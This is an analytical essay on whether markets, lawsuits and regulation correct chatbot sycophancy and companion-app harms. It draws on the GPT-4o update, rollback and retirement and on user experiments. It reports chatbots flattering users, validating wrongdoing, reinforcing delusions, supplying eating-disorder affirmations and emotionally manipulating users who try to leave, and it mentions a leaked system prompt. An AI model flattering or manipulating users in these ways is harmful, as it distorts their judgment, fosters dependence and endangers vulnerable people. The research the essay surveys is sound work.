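# Whether Markets, Lawsuits and Regulation Correct the Harms of Engagement-Driven Chatbots

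## The harms, and the claim that ordinary pressures will fix them

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Companies earn money from chatbots through subscriptions and advertising, so they have a reason to practise engagement optimization, which means designing or training a product so that people use it more often, for longer or more loyally. Much of this is harmless, since quick and useful answers also bring people back. But flattery, emotional pressure to stay in a conversation, and agreement with a delusion can all increase use while hurting the user, and the result is called engagement-driven harm.

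People who accept that these harms occur disagree about whether ordinary pressures will fix them. Some expect bad publicity, departing customers, lawsuits and consumer law to correct them, as they do with other faulty products. Others think that users reward the behaviour that hurts them, so ordinary commercial pressure makes the harms worse. The answer also bears on the broader hope that the pursuit of profit will keep AI safe as it grows more capable.

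### Sycophancy and companion chatbots

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests support. The most obvious form is agreeing with a false statement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a form that is harder to detect, which they call social sycophancy, where the model affirms the user whether or not it agrees with what the user said. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, a reply that they did what was right for them disagrees with the user but still flatters them.

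Suppose a man asks two chatbots whether it was wrong to be honest, because his sister has stopped answering his calls since he told her wedding guests about her debts. One answers, "Honesty takes courage, and you showed it. If she can't face the truth, that is hers to work through." The other answers, "The debts were hers to talk about, and her wedding was a bad place to bring them up. You could ring her and apologise." The man will probably enjoy the first answer more, but the second is more likely to reconcile him with his sister. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, reports a real, milder case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the litterer "commendable" for having looked for a bin.

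It is not always easy to tell when a chatbot's sycophancy is harmful. Mike Caulfield points out in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful* that information technology must often take people at their word in order to work.

Sycophancy can appear without anyone intending it. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. Raters or users mark the reply they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. If people tend to prefer agreement, the model comes to agree more. Developers may then run an A/B test, in which they give two versions to separate groups of users and keep the one people like better or return to more often, which favours agreement again. O'Brien quotes a 2024 paper from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that attributes sycophancy partly to human preferences of this kind.

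A companion chatbot is one built or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are the standard examples, but *Tool or Companion?* (Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) notes that people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company. The paper reports some evidence of benefit, including better mood and less loneliness in the short term. In *From Bans to Recalls*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) lists the design features that make these products seem like a person: a human voice, memory of past conversations, an invented life story and expressions of need. Some chatbots respond with pleas to stay when a user tries to leave. Bernstein cites surveys in which 52% of Americans use chatbots weekly and 33% of teenagers have used one for personal interactions such as friendship or emotional support.

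### What the evidence for each harm consists of

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025) gathered reports of harms including bad medical advice, lost money and psychosis. Four kinds of harm matter most for the dispute over remedies, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Distorted judgment is the best-supported harm, because researchers can flatter volunteers about a small quarrel with little risk. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single flattering reply or conversation made people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They assigned participants at random, so the flattery caused the difference. But they mostly measured ratings and intentions immediately afterwards, so the effect on participants' actual relationships is unknown.

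The findings on dependence are mixed. Bernstein, who favours strict regulation, reads the research as showing that moderate use has some advantages while heavy, long-term use increases loneliness. But lonely people may also use chatbots more, and a correlation doesn't show which came first. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found personally meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but no good proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction. "Dependence" is therefore safer to use as a loose word for heavy reliance than as a diagnosis.

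The evidence for reinforced delusion consists of chat logs and personal testimony. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced false and even dangerous beliefs, and CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* collects users' own accounts. Logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they don't show how the person would have fared without it. Because these logs came from people with delusions, they also can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among users at large. Figures on frequency are also easily misread. According to Caulfield, readers wrongly took an Anthropic paper to mean that one chatbot interaction in 1,500 ends in a psychotic break.

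The most serious charge against chatbots is that they fail users in a suicidal crisis. It is also the hardest to study, because researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people at random to a worse chatbot. Much of what the public knows comes from legal complaints in which families allege that chatbots encouraged a relative's suicide, and these give only one side's account. Bernstein states one such allegation, about a teenager and a Character.AI companion, as fact, but it should be treated as an allegation. There is also limited evidence that chatbots can help. Bernstein cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about 1 in 5 young people ask chatbots for mental health advice, up from about 1 in 8 a year earlier.

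Bernstein treats missing guardrails, the safeguards that should stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, as a separate problem from the engagement model. The distinction is useful for considering remedies, because a company can have its chatbot show a crisis line's number without losing much usage, but making the chatbot less agreeable may take away something users like.

### The product-defect view

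According to the product-defect view, engagement-driven harms are ordinary product defects, which markets, courts and consumer law will correct. The correction would look something like the recall of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, a phone that went on sale in August 2016 and whose batteries overheated. Samsung received 92 US reports of overheating, including 26 of burns, according to *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones*, a notice from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The company halted sales, and about two weeks later the commission began an official recall of about 1 million phones. Samsung said the battery was slightly too big for its compartment, which pinched it and caused a short circuit, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung recalls about 1 million Galaxy Note 7* (2016). Some replacement phones also failed. The commission expanded the recall after 23 new reports since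 September, according to the CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents*. This second recall came about two months after the phone went on sale.

The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that firms would often make their products safer even if nobody could sue them, because sales may fall when products harm buyers. This argument requires consumers to know the risks and consequences of what they choose, as the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* acknowledges.

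An essay on internet safety from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Businesses have an incentive to build what customers demand, and parents who worried about chatbots soon got controls. OpenAI let them link accounts and set time limits, and Meta let them turn off one-to-one chats with its AI characters. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute adds, in the *Washington Examiner*'s *False GUARD* (2026), that models improve faster than legislators can write laws. On KORA, a benchmark of child safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 scored 37% and its GPT-5.4 of March 2026 scored 71%. That near doubling in under two years is hard to dismiss, although the benchmark does not measure how many children were harmed.

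One can hold this view without opposing all new rules. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, recommends that policymakers encourage meaningful parental controls, and argues against bans and sweeping age restrictions.

### Why flattery may not behave like a bad battery

The phone fault was easier to correct because owners could see the damage and hated it, engineers could trace it to a part, and a phone that does not burn is a better phone. Users may not see flattery as a fault at all. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, volunteers rated flattering replies higher in quality, were more willing to use the flattering model again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem.

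*Adam Newgas's Shortform* suggests that cigarettes are the better comparison, because users protested when OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering. Bernstein sees competition as the problem, since a company that builds a safer and less addictive companion loses users to rivals that do not. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that a large AI company that optimizes for revenue and engagement will necessarily drift towards sycophancy.

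"Necessarily" looks too strong. OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o based on users' approval, despite the doubts of some expert testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* calls this "the wrong call", and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Users' approval is therefore not the only thing a company responds to. Parents, reporters and the company's own staff can object to what a user enjoys.

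The two sides disagree less about whether companies respond to pressure than about whether that pressure leads them to reduce harms or worsen them. The answer may vary from harm to harm, depending on whether people whose opinion matters to the company can see the damage and whether fixing it would make the product less attractive. A chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal teenager horrifies people who read the transcript, but few people, and least of all the user, are horrified when a chatbot sides with its user in every family quarrel.

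The recall is also weaker evidence than it seems that markets correct harms on their own. Bernstein observes that most recalls are voluntary, but that companies make them knowing an agency could order one, which pushes them to test carefully beforehand. Bernstein wants an agency to have that power over companion chatbots, so the recall can be cited in support of regulation as well as markets.

### Four steps from harm to correction

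Whichever pressure does the work, a correction has to get through four steps.

1. **Someone notices the harm.** The owner of a burning phone does so at once. When a chatbot has skewed a user's judgment, the discovery may fall to relatives, clinicians or researchers.
2. **The company bears a cost.** It may lose customers, pay damages or fines, or suffer in reputation. The cost has to outweigh what the behaviour earns.
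3. **The product changes.** An apology or a warning in small print leaves the chatbot as it was.
4. **Somebody outside the company can check that harm fell.** Otherwise the public has only the company's word that the change worked.

A company can pay a settlement without changing its chatbot, or make changes that don't help anyone. With the Note 7, continued reports of overheating to the safety commission showed that the first remedy had failed. Chatbots have no equally obvious signal. When OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users show signs of psychosis or self-harm, it warned that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. Three former federal consumer-protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that occasional figures on measures the company chose itself cannot show whether harms are declining.

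Law can force some of these steps, although lawyers have not yet agreed on how to classify companion chatbots. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) lists consumer products, online platforms, medical tools and relationship-like technologies among the possible categories. Three legal instruments recur in the American debate.

A lawsuit by an injured user or family can force a company to hand over internal documents and, if the claim succeeds, to pay damages. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists negligence, failure to warn and design defect (a flaw in the product's design rather than in how one unit was made) among the usual claims. A judgment binds only the company in court, but the prospect of damages may deter other companies from carelessness.

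Public authorities, typically state attorneys general or the Federal Trade Commission, bring consumer-protection actions under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. These actions can force a company to stop the practice, correct what it tells customers and pay penalties or refunds, even if no injured user sues.

A regulation sets duties in advance for every company within its scope. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes how regulation can force companies to test their models, publish reports and show how they reduce foreseeable harms. Regulation can also bar children from using a product, or make companies give outside researchers the access needed to find out whether harm fell.

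## What happened when users complained: the case of GPT-4o

Lawsuits and regulation take years, but bad publicity and cancelled subscriptions can reach a company within a day. OpenAI faced this faster pressure over GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made it too flattering. In August, users complained that OpenAI had replaced it with a less warm model.

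### The update of April 2025

The fullest official account of the April update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When OpenAI trains a model on feedback, it scores each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

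Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' measured approval than to the experts' impressions and launched the new version.

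For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and a handful reached A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track, but its explanation of the decision does not mention return visits.

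The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. That team thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise.

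OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted examples to mock it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. To Vima, which republished a Wall Street Journal article on the model, describes a user who asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realized. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more worrying case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

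The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the fault "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI had already changed the system prompt on Sunday night. This is the set of standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the old instructions, including one to match the user's "vibe". On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

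This is good evidence for the product-defect view. Within days and without a court order or a new law, OpenAI withdrew a version that had raised return visits. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. But users could see the flattery and found it ridiculous, and OpenAI had an older version ready to restore.

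### What the rollback left in place

That older version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. During the uproar over HH, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it would have lost the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a model that its maker thought too flattering. The mockery had been about the change from GG to HH, and the rollback reversed only that change.

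OpenAI had other warnings that spring, from users who were delighted with ChatGPT. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A company that waits for complaints before looking for problems would have counted these users as successes.

The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though, as in other studies of heavy use, unhappy people may have used it more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company took up the idea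 only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. OpenAI therefore responded more slowly to a possible sign of dependence than to the embarrassing flattery, which it dealt with in a weekend.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. It immediately replaced GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI gave no notice period and that the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to simplify the product, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

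Many users were furious, and OpenAI reversed course even faster than in April. A day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. On 12 August he said that all paying users had it back and would get "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it. Free users did not get it back. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's traits.

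Users' complaints went beyond the loss of GPT-4o's flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), the switcher that chose a model for each request worked badly at launch, so GPT-5 sometimes performed much worse than it should have, and subscribers also objected to usage limits. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user wrote that the new model was like "meeting a new person". Others complained mainly that nobody had asked them. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also made demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts that said little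 or nothing about lost choice, though the first group contained only 31 posts.

The posts came from just 381 accounts, so they cannot show what most of ChatGPT's users wanted, but some people clearly valued the relationship itself. Users who depend on a chatbot can see their behaviour as love for a product, in which case they have no reason to report it as a fault.

Commercial pressure that autumn added to the pressure from the campaign. In October Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month Altman said that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and OpenAI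 later let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. A chatbot can also be warm without being sycophantic, since a friendly one can still tell users they are wrong. But a target for daily users counts people who return for reassurance the same as those who return for good advice.

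### Retirement

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) justified the removal by saying that newer models now offered the warmth and the help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying customers could use it and they had to pick it from a menu for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% of all users could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to To Vima.

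The announcement did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had given another reason in internal meetings: the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and wanted to move people to safer alternatives. Lawyers suing OpenAI credit their lawsuits for the decision. Altman had already said in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, while promising that paying adults could keep it for now. These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. The fall in usage also made the decision easier. Staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, but by January 2026 nearly all of its users had moved to its successors.

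The protest was larger than in August. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman". In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% referred to trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate substitute. A language model sorted the posts, so these shares are approximate.

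OpenAI therefore does not always give its most devoted customers what they ask for. Still, GPT-4o stayed on sale for six months after the company first tried to withdraw it, and for more than three months after its chief executive said publicly that it was harming people. The users who complained most wanted the model to stay, so user complaints did not cause its retirement. If concern about harm played a part, the pressure came from doctors, journalists, families and lawyers.

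OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers also directly shaped its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Tests of those models are needed to tell whether they kept the warmth without the sycophancy, since GPT-4o's retirement alone does not show this.

### Whether anyone left

In theory, a company corrects a fault because customers leave or because it fears they will. There are no figures on how many customers left in April, and a fault that lasted a few days would hardly show up in monthly subscription numbers. OpenAI seems to have responded to ridicule before anyone could count lost customers.

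There is more evidence for August, but it is weak. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users announced on Reddit that they had cancelled their subscriptions, but it does not say how many. The app tracker Apptopia recorded a fall in the time Americans spent in ChatGPT's app, from 28 minutes a day on 30 July to 20.5 in late October. This may not have been a reaction to the colder GPT-5. Grant's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* dates the slowdown from mid-September, more than a month after the launch, and links it to new image and video tools from Google and Meta. The number of daily users had flattened out, so the figures mostly show people spending less time in the app. Shorter sessions could even be a good sign, if they result from a chatbot that does less to prolong conversations.

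Later figures are no easier to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT was losing consumer market share, but also that one in five AI users now used several apps, so a rival can gain a user without ChatGPT losing one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) said that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber defections remained a challenge. It also said that Anthropic was gaining ground in coding and business, which has little to do with flattery. People also cancel over prices and boycott companies over politics, and none of these figures shows how many left because they found ChatGPT too flattering, or not flattering enough.

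Some people leave because of flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts and comments from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum between July and December 2025. It found that some users had switched to rivals such as Grok because they wanted blunter answers, and others had stopped talking to chatbots about personal matters. But positive feelings about sycophancy appeared in about 10% of the discussion and serious concern in about 9%. These are rough counts based on keywords, but they don't suggest a widespread backlash.

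About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions that make ChatGPT less flattering. Users annoyed by flattery can switch much of it off in a few minutes, which is easier than moving to a rival. But the default stays the same for everyone else, including people who have not noticed a problem.

The people most attached to GPT-4o rarely talked about leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few accounts of people moving elsewhere. Lai explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying to protest). Many in the campaign thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so moving to a rival would still mean losing it, and protest was their only remaining option. It may also simply be that people who had already settled on another chatbot had little reason to keep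 posting under #keep4o.

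## Whether users want validation

Experiments can show better than subscription figures how much people value flattery, because researchers can give different groups chatbots that differ mainly in how readily they agree with users. Competition pushes companies toward more or less flattery depending on which chatbot users prefer.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether users want validation. In some, people clearly prefer the chatbot that flatters them, while in others they slightly prefer the one without extra flattery. Much of the conflict comes from what each team compared the flattering chatbot with. People dislike a chatbot that is less agreeable than the ones they are used to, but making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable does little or nothing to make them like it more.

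### Flattery compared with criticism

The best-known evidence of demand for flattery comes from Cheng and colleagues. They first measured how often chatbots flatter users, by giving 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

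Two of the three experiments, with about 800 people each, used imaginary disputes. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their supposed actions. In the third, another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After the live chats, the flattered group rated themselves 25% more in the right than the criticised group and 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imaginary disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of the criticised group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered group.

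Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with a similar question. Their judgment of the quarrel did not change significantly when the reply sounded warm rather than machine-like, or when the researchers said a person had written it.

These experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that told the user they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't use a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer validation to disapproval, but not that a company could win customers by making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable.

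Research on politics has a similar limit. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. People preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them more often. Short conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Participants also thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

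A flattering chatbot usually validates users and gives them one-sided facts at the same time. The third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, separated the two by having some chatbots give facts about the topic and others only validate or disagree. Validation made the conversation enjoyable, but one-sided facts did most to make views more extreme. A company might therefore be able to keep much of what users enjoy while giving them both sides of an argument.

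### Flattery compared with an ordinary chatbot

Companies usually start with an agreeable chatbot and decide whether to make it more or less so. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effect of making one more agreeable on 1,510 American adults. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked for about three minutes to a chatbot that imitated products like ChatGPT. Before others, they talked to a version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. They made the remaining decisions without a chatbot.

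The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since on average 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's first inclination. In the more sycophantic version the figure was 77%. Participants rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that participants wanted more flattery. Participants cared more about which model they got. Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, which participants rated 0.18 points more useful and asked for again about 5 percentage points more often. A company trying to please these users would have done better to improve the model than to make it more flattering.

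Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested the second option, a chatbot less agreeable than usual. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to flatter, either mildly or strongly. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the ordinary version 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the version told to put accuracy first. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one, and people exchanged about the same number of messages with all four.

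The independent version, which people liked least, was also the most reliable. All four versions did about equally well on neutral test questions. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the independent version still ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one and 9% for the strongly flattering one. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on their emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

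Only about 50 people discussed policy with each version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. Their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, and they note that participants may have disliked the independent version's manner more than its disagreement. If so, a company could make a chatbot more honest without losing much goodwill, provided it took care over the wording.

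In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The neutral chatbot was less validating than an ordinary one, because a second step removed affirming language from its replies. Even so, 45% of people preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot, which is a large market for a company that wants to offer a less flattering one.

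Together, these results suggest that satisfaction rises with agreeableness up to about the level of today's chatbots and then flattens. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have found the amount of validation that users like best. If so, competition would not make chatbots ever more flattering, but it would not reduce the flattery either, since the first company to cut it might leave its users less satisfied.

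OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, is a reason for doubt because it raised return visits, although it also changed other things.

If extra flattery won customers, models would probably have become more sycophantic over time. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by sending the standard opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could be chance (p = 0.136). The messages concerned economic decisions, and flattery in personal advice may have changed differently. The comparison could also miss a change as brief as the April update.

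### Whether flattery distorts decisions

Demand for flattery would matter less if flattery did no harm. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups was about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

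This is probably because even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things the user has not thought of. But the more sycophantic version did not narrow the gap significantly, because the extra flattery cancelled out most of the benefit of the advice.

This is hard to reconcile with the stubbornness that Cheng and colleagues found. Perhaps people take advice about investments more calmly than advice about their own quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but they accept that flattery may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

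Abstract problems do not always protect people, however. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule from examples. Participants who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became more confident, but those who got random examples instead found the rule nearly five times as often. The effect may depend on whether the chatbot adds anything new. Advice on an investment can bring up a risk the user forgot, while an example that merely fits the user's guess teaches them very little.

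The choice of comparison group probably explains more. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much the flattery made people stubborn and how much the criticism made them contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team includes two researchers from the earlier experiments, tested a flattering chatbot against a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the flattered group did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. The political experiments fit this pattern. They included chatbots with no special instructions, which Conlon and Schwardmann report had no effect on people's attitudes.

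Part of the harm in the quarrel experiments may therefore be the loss of a benefit, the honest criticism that would have led someone to apologise. This makes little difference to the sister waiting for an apology, but it makes the harm harder to notice, because the user ends up roughly where they started and has no obvious injury to complain about.

### Longer use and heavier users

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans to test whether people tire of flattery, which a single conversation cannot show. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. The conversations were about doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do damage.

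Throughout the three weeks, the flattered group found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

The flattered group also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This was one of many outcomes measured, and not a main one, so the finding needs to be replicated. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and emotional well-being did not differ. Users are unlikely to connect such a small drop in satisfaction with the chatbot if they feel better after every conversation with it.

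About 16% of the people given a chatbot failed to finish all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three versions. So people given the less pleasant chatbots mostly kept using them, but they were paid to and could not switch to a more flattering one.

There is little evidence on heavier users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot narrowed the gap between choices more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated in people with weak social ties. But weekly use is now quite common, and probably few of these volunteers resembled the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

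Reddit posts suggest some of what such averages can hide. In the discussions Noshin and colleagues examined, many people found ChatGPT's praise merely irritating. Some tested it with deliberately bad ideas, or asked Claude or Gemini the same question to see whether they were more critical. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation, and about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. Severe harms that affect a very small share of users (tail harms) would barely change the averages in any of these experiments.

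### Keeping people who want to leave

A chatbot can also keep people engaged through behaviour they don't enjoy. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times in each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without manipulating users who want to leave.

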